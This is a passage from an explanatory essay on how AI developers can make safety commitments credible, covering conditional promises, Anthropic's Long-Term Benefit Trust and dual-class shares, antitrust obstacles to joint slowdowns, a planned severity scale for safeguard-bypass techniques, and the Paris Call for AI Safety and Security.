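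Conditional promises can support restraint, as they do in the race models, if each developer can see that the others are keeping theirs. But if every developer waits for evidence that the others are careful, all of them can stay careless without breaking a promise. This is especially likely for training-time safety work, because rivals see little of it.

An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That is a good argument for attaching conditions to a pause, because pausing gives rivals time to catch up. It is a weaker argument for attaching them to precautions that take little time or money, such as keeping records of training or letting outsiders read risk reports.

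### Can a company tie its own hands?

A company can make its promises more credible by giving power to people who gain little from breaking them. Anthropic described such a structure in its October 2026 filing to go public, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost everything else, the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share.

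The trustees resemble the independent agency, since they do not personally profit when Anthropic releases a model early. They can ask for outside reviews of its risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic can change its safety policy without their approval. To stop a change, they would probably have to rely on the directors they elected or replace them, which could take longer than releasing a model.

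The founders' votes protect the company from shareholders who might want less safety spending, but not from the founders changing their minds. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity while keeping these votes. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, although they may still want the shares they donate to be worth more.

The founders' control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share. The Trust's power to elect directors has no end date, but Anthropic's governing documents can change. The structure determines who makes decisions for now, but it does not require the decision-makers to pause or to spend a particular amount on safety.

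### Can developers bind one another?

Developers could also promise each other to slow down or to do a minimum amount of safety work. A contract with penalties would let each be careful without fearing that the others would race ahead. Competition law makes such a contract risky, because delaying products may leave customers with worse products or higher prices.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

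According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish agreements about safety methods from agreements about how many models to release and when. Companies could then share tests or warn each other about flaws with less legal risk, but they might still be unable to enforce a joint pause.

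After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much dangerous capability a technique unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Such a scale could help a regulator commit to punishing serious failures but not minor ones.

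The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 commits its signatories to less than a contract would. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

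A company that skips outside testing can say that the testing was not appropriate, much as OpenAI could say that its 20 percent would come later. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because others can notice when a company did not report an incident that later becomes public. Alerts could also help developers find the same flaw in their own models sooner. But they arrive after something has gone wrong, and a company can share every alert without revealing how much safety work it did during training.
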